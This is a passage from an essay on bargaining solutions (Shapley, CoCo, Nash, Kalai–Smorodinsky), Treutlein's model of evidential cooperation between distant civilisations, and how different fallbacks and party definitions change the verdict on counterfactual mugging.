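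*Unifying Bargaining*, Diffractor's sequence of posts, sets out to prove that the CoCo value, the Shapley value and Nash's solution are special cases of one general solution. The Shapley value gives each player the average of what she adds to the total over all the orders in which the players could join. If Ann joins first, she adds the $2 she could earn alone. If she joins second, she adds $8, since the total rises from Ben's $2 to $10. The average is $5, which is also her share under Nash's solution and, if neither player can make threats, her CoCo value.

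This agreement makes the choice among the three less arbitrary when people are dividing money. It doesn't help with choosing the fallback, because every calculation used the same one, the $2 that each person could earn alone. The CoCo value also needs a common, transferable currency, and hypotheses about what is valuable have no such currency. Diffractor's *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)* starts from Harsanyi's theorem, which calls for a weighted sum but doesn't specify the weights. We can then see a bargaining solution as a way of finding the weights, as with Demski's fair prior.

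People who know the rival solutions can exploit the choice between them. Nalebuff (2019) describes negotiating with a company 2,000 times the size of his own, whose buying power could save $5 million on ingredients. He observes that when two views of a fair division give different results, each side picks the one that favours it, and the same can happen with the axioms behind the bargaining solutions. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which divisions a society could most easily sustain as a norm when people can break it at a cost. The answer is Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money, depending on the assumptions about what people can impose, which suggests that none of them is the natural solution in all circumstances.

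### Agents who can't communicate

A shared choice of solution matters most when the parties cannot discuss it. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, considers civilisations so far apart that they can never affect one another. If the universe is large enough, some of them probably reason much as we do, so our decision to cooperate is evidence that they will cooperate too. Civilisations that care about what happens elsewhere could then all benefit if each promoted a mixture of everyone's values.

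Distant civilisations would have to arrive at the same mixture independently. Treutlein shows that they must all maximise the same weighted sum of utilities to reach a Pareto optimal result. He rejects setting the weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale, for example by equalising their variance, because this can leave some civilisations worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. He compares Nash's solution with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and suggests that Nash's could be a Schelling point, an answer that people choose without communicating because they expect others to choose it. This reason for using Nash's solution doesn't depend on fairness, but it is only as strong as our grounds for thinking that distant civilisations would find the same axioms natural.

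The fallback is uncertain here too. An obvious candidate is a Nash equilibrium, in which each civilisation does what is best by its own values given what the others do. Another is the result of each civilisation choosing threats to improve its position. Treutlein shows that this can lead to agreements worse than a Nash equilibrium, as happened to Ben. He thinks coercion shouldn't matter when nobody can deliver a threat. But nobody can deliver an offer either, so if imagined bargaining matters, imagined threats may too.

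The list of parties can also be unstable, because some of the civilisations may do better by leaving the general agreement and cooperating only with one another. Treutlein finds that they sometimes have reason to do this under Nash's solution. In some cases, no agreement that improves on the Nash equilibrium is safe from such defections, because two parties' cooperation can harm a third. He considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the fallback.

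The parties must also guess who else exists. In Treutlein's model with two types of civilisation and returns that grow with the square root of resources, the gains from trade are roughly proportional to the square of each type's belief in the other, so halving the belief leaves about a quarter of the gains. The gains shrink more slowly as belief falls if returns are logarithmic.

### The verdicts on counterfactual mugging

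Counterfactual mugging is a simple case that shows how much the fallback, the weights and the list of parties matter. The agent must decide whether to hand over $100 if a coin lands tails for the sake of $10,000 if it lands heads. Each verdict below comes from applying the rule's definition before the toss.

Maximising expected dollars favours paying, as we saw, since it gains $4,950 on average. An agent with wealth W that maximises the geometric expectation of its wealth should pay if

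√((W + 10,000)(W − 100)) > W.

Squaring both sides and cancelling W² leaves 9,900W > 1,000,000, so W must exceed about $101. Someone with exactly $100 would have nothing left on tails, and no prize on heads could make up for that. If the prize were only $200, W would have to exceed $200. If she waits until the coin has landed tails and then compares W − 100 with W, she refuses however rich she is.

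An agent that follows a Nash bargain with updateful choice as the fallback pays if the coin lies inside one hypothesis. It refuses if heads and tails are separate parties that care only about money in their own branch, since paying would leave the tails party $100 below its fallback. A mixed policy doesn't help, because if the agent pays with probability q and Omega reduces its own payment in proportion, the tails party still loses 100q dollars. The agent would also refuse under any other bargaining solution that protects each party's fallback, including Kalai–Smorodinsky.

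Separate parties agree to pay if they care equally about both branches, because each then counts the same gain of $10,000 − $100 = $9,900. The tails party can benefit from paying even if it cares much less about the heads branch than its own. If it values a dollar in the heads branch at k times a dollar in its own, paying benefits it whenever 10,000k > 100, or k > 0.01.

Changing only the fallback, with the same two self-interested parties, gives still other answers. If the fallback is to let a randomly chosen party decide, the agent pays with probability one half. Raising that probability hurts tails and lowering it hurts heads, so the parties stay at one half. Using each party's worst result as the fallback also gives one half, because the gains are then 10,000q and 100(1 − q), and their product is largest at q = 1/2. If the fallback is to have no money in either branch, and the agent must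 either pay or refuse outright, the product is (W + 10,000)(W − 100) for paying and W² for refusing. Comparing these products is equivalent to comparing the geometric expectations of wealth, so the threshold is again $101.

| Rule | Parties | Fallback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | None needed | None needed | Pay |
| Geometric expectation of wealth | None needed | None needed | Pay if wealth exceeds about $101 |
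| Nash bargain | Heads and tails, each caring about its own branch | Updateful choice | Refuse |
| Nash bargain | Heads and tails, each caring about its own branch | Random party, or worst result for each | Pay with probability 1/2 |
| Nash bargain | Heads and tails, each caring about its own branch | No money in either branch | Pay if wealth exceeds about $101 |
| Nash bargain | One hypothesis containing the coin | Updateful choice | Pay |
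| Nash bargain | Heads and tails, each caring equally about both branches | Updateful choice | Pay |

Someone who already thinks a rational agent pays could use the table to reject the inputs that lead to refusal, but then the case would no longer test the rule. Demski's sketch of grouping worlds by what the agent might turn out to care about gives an independent reason to put both results of the coin toss inside one hypothesis, since the agent learns nothing about its values from a fair toss. Garrabrant's defence of Kelly betting supports separating them, because it treats the versions of the agent who see heads and tails as separate owners of its money. With the updateful fallback, the tails version would then keep its $100.
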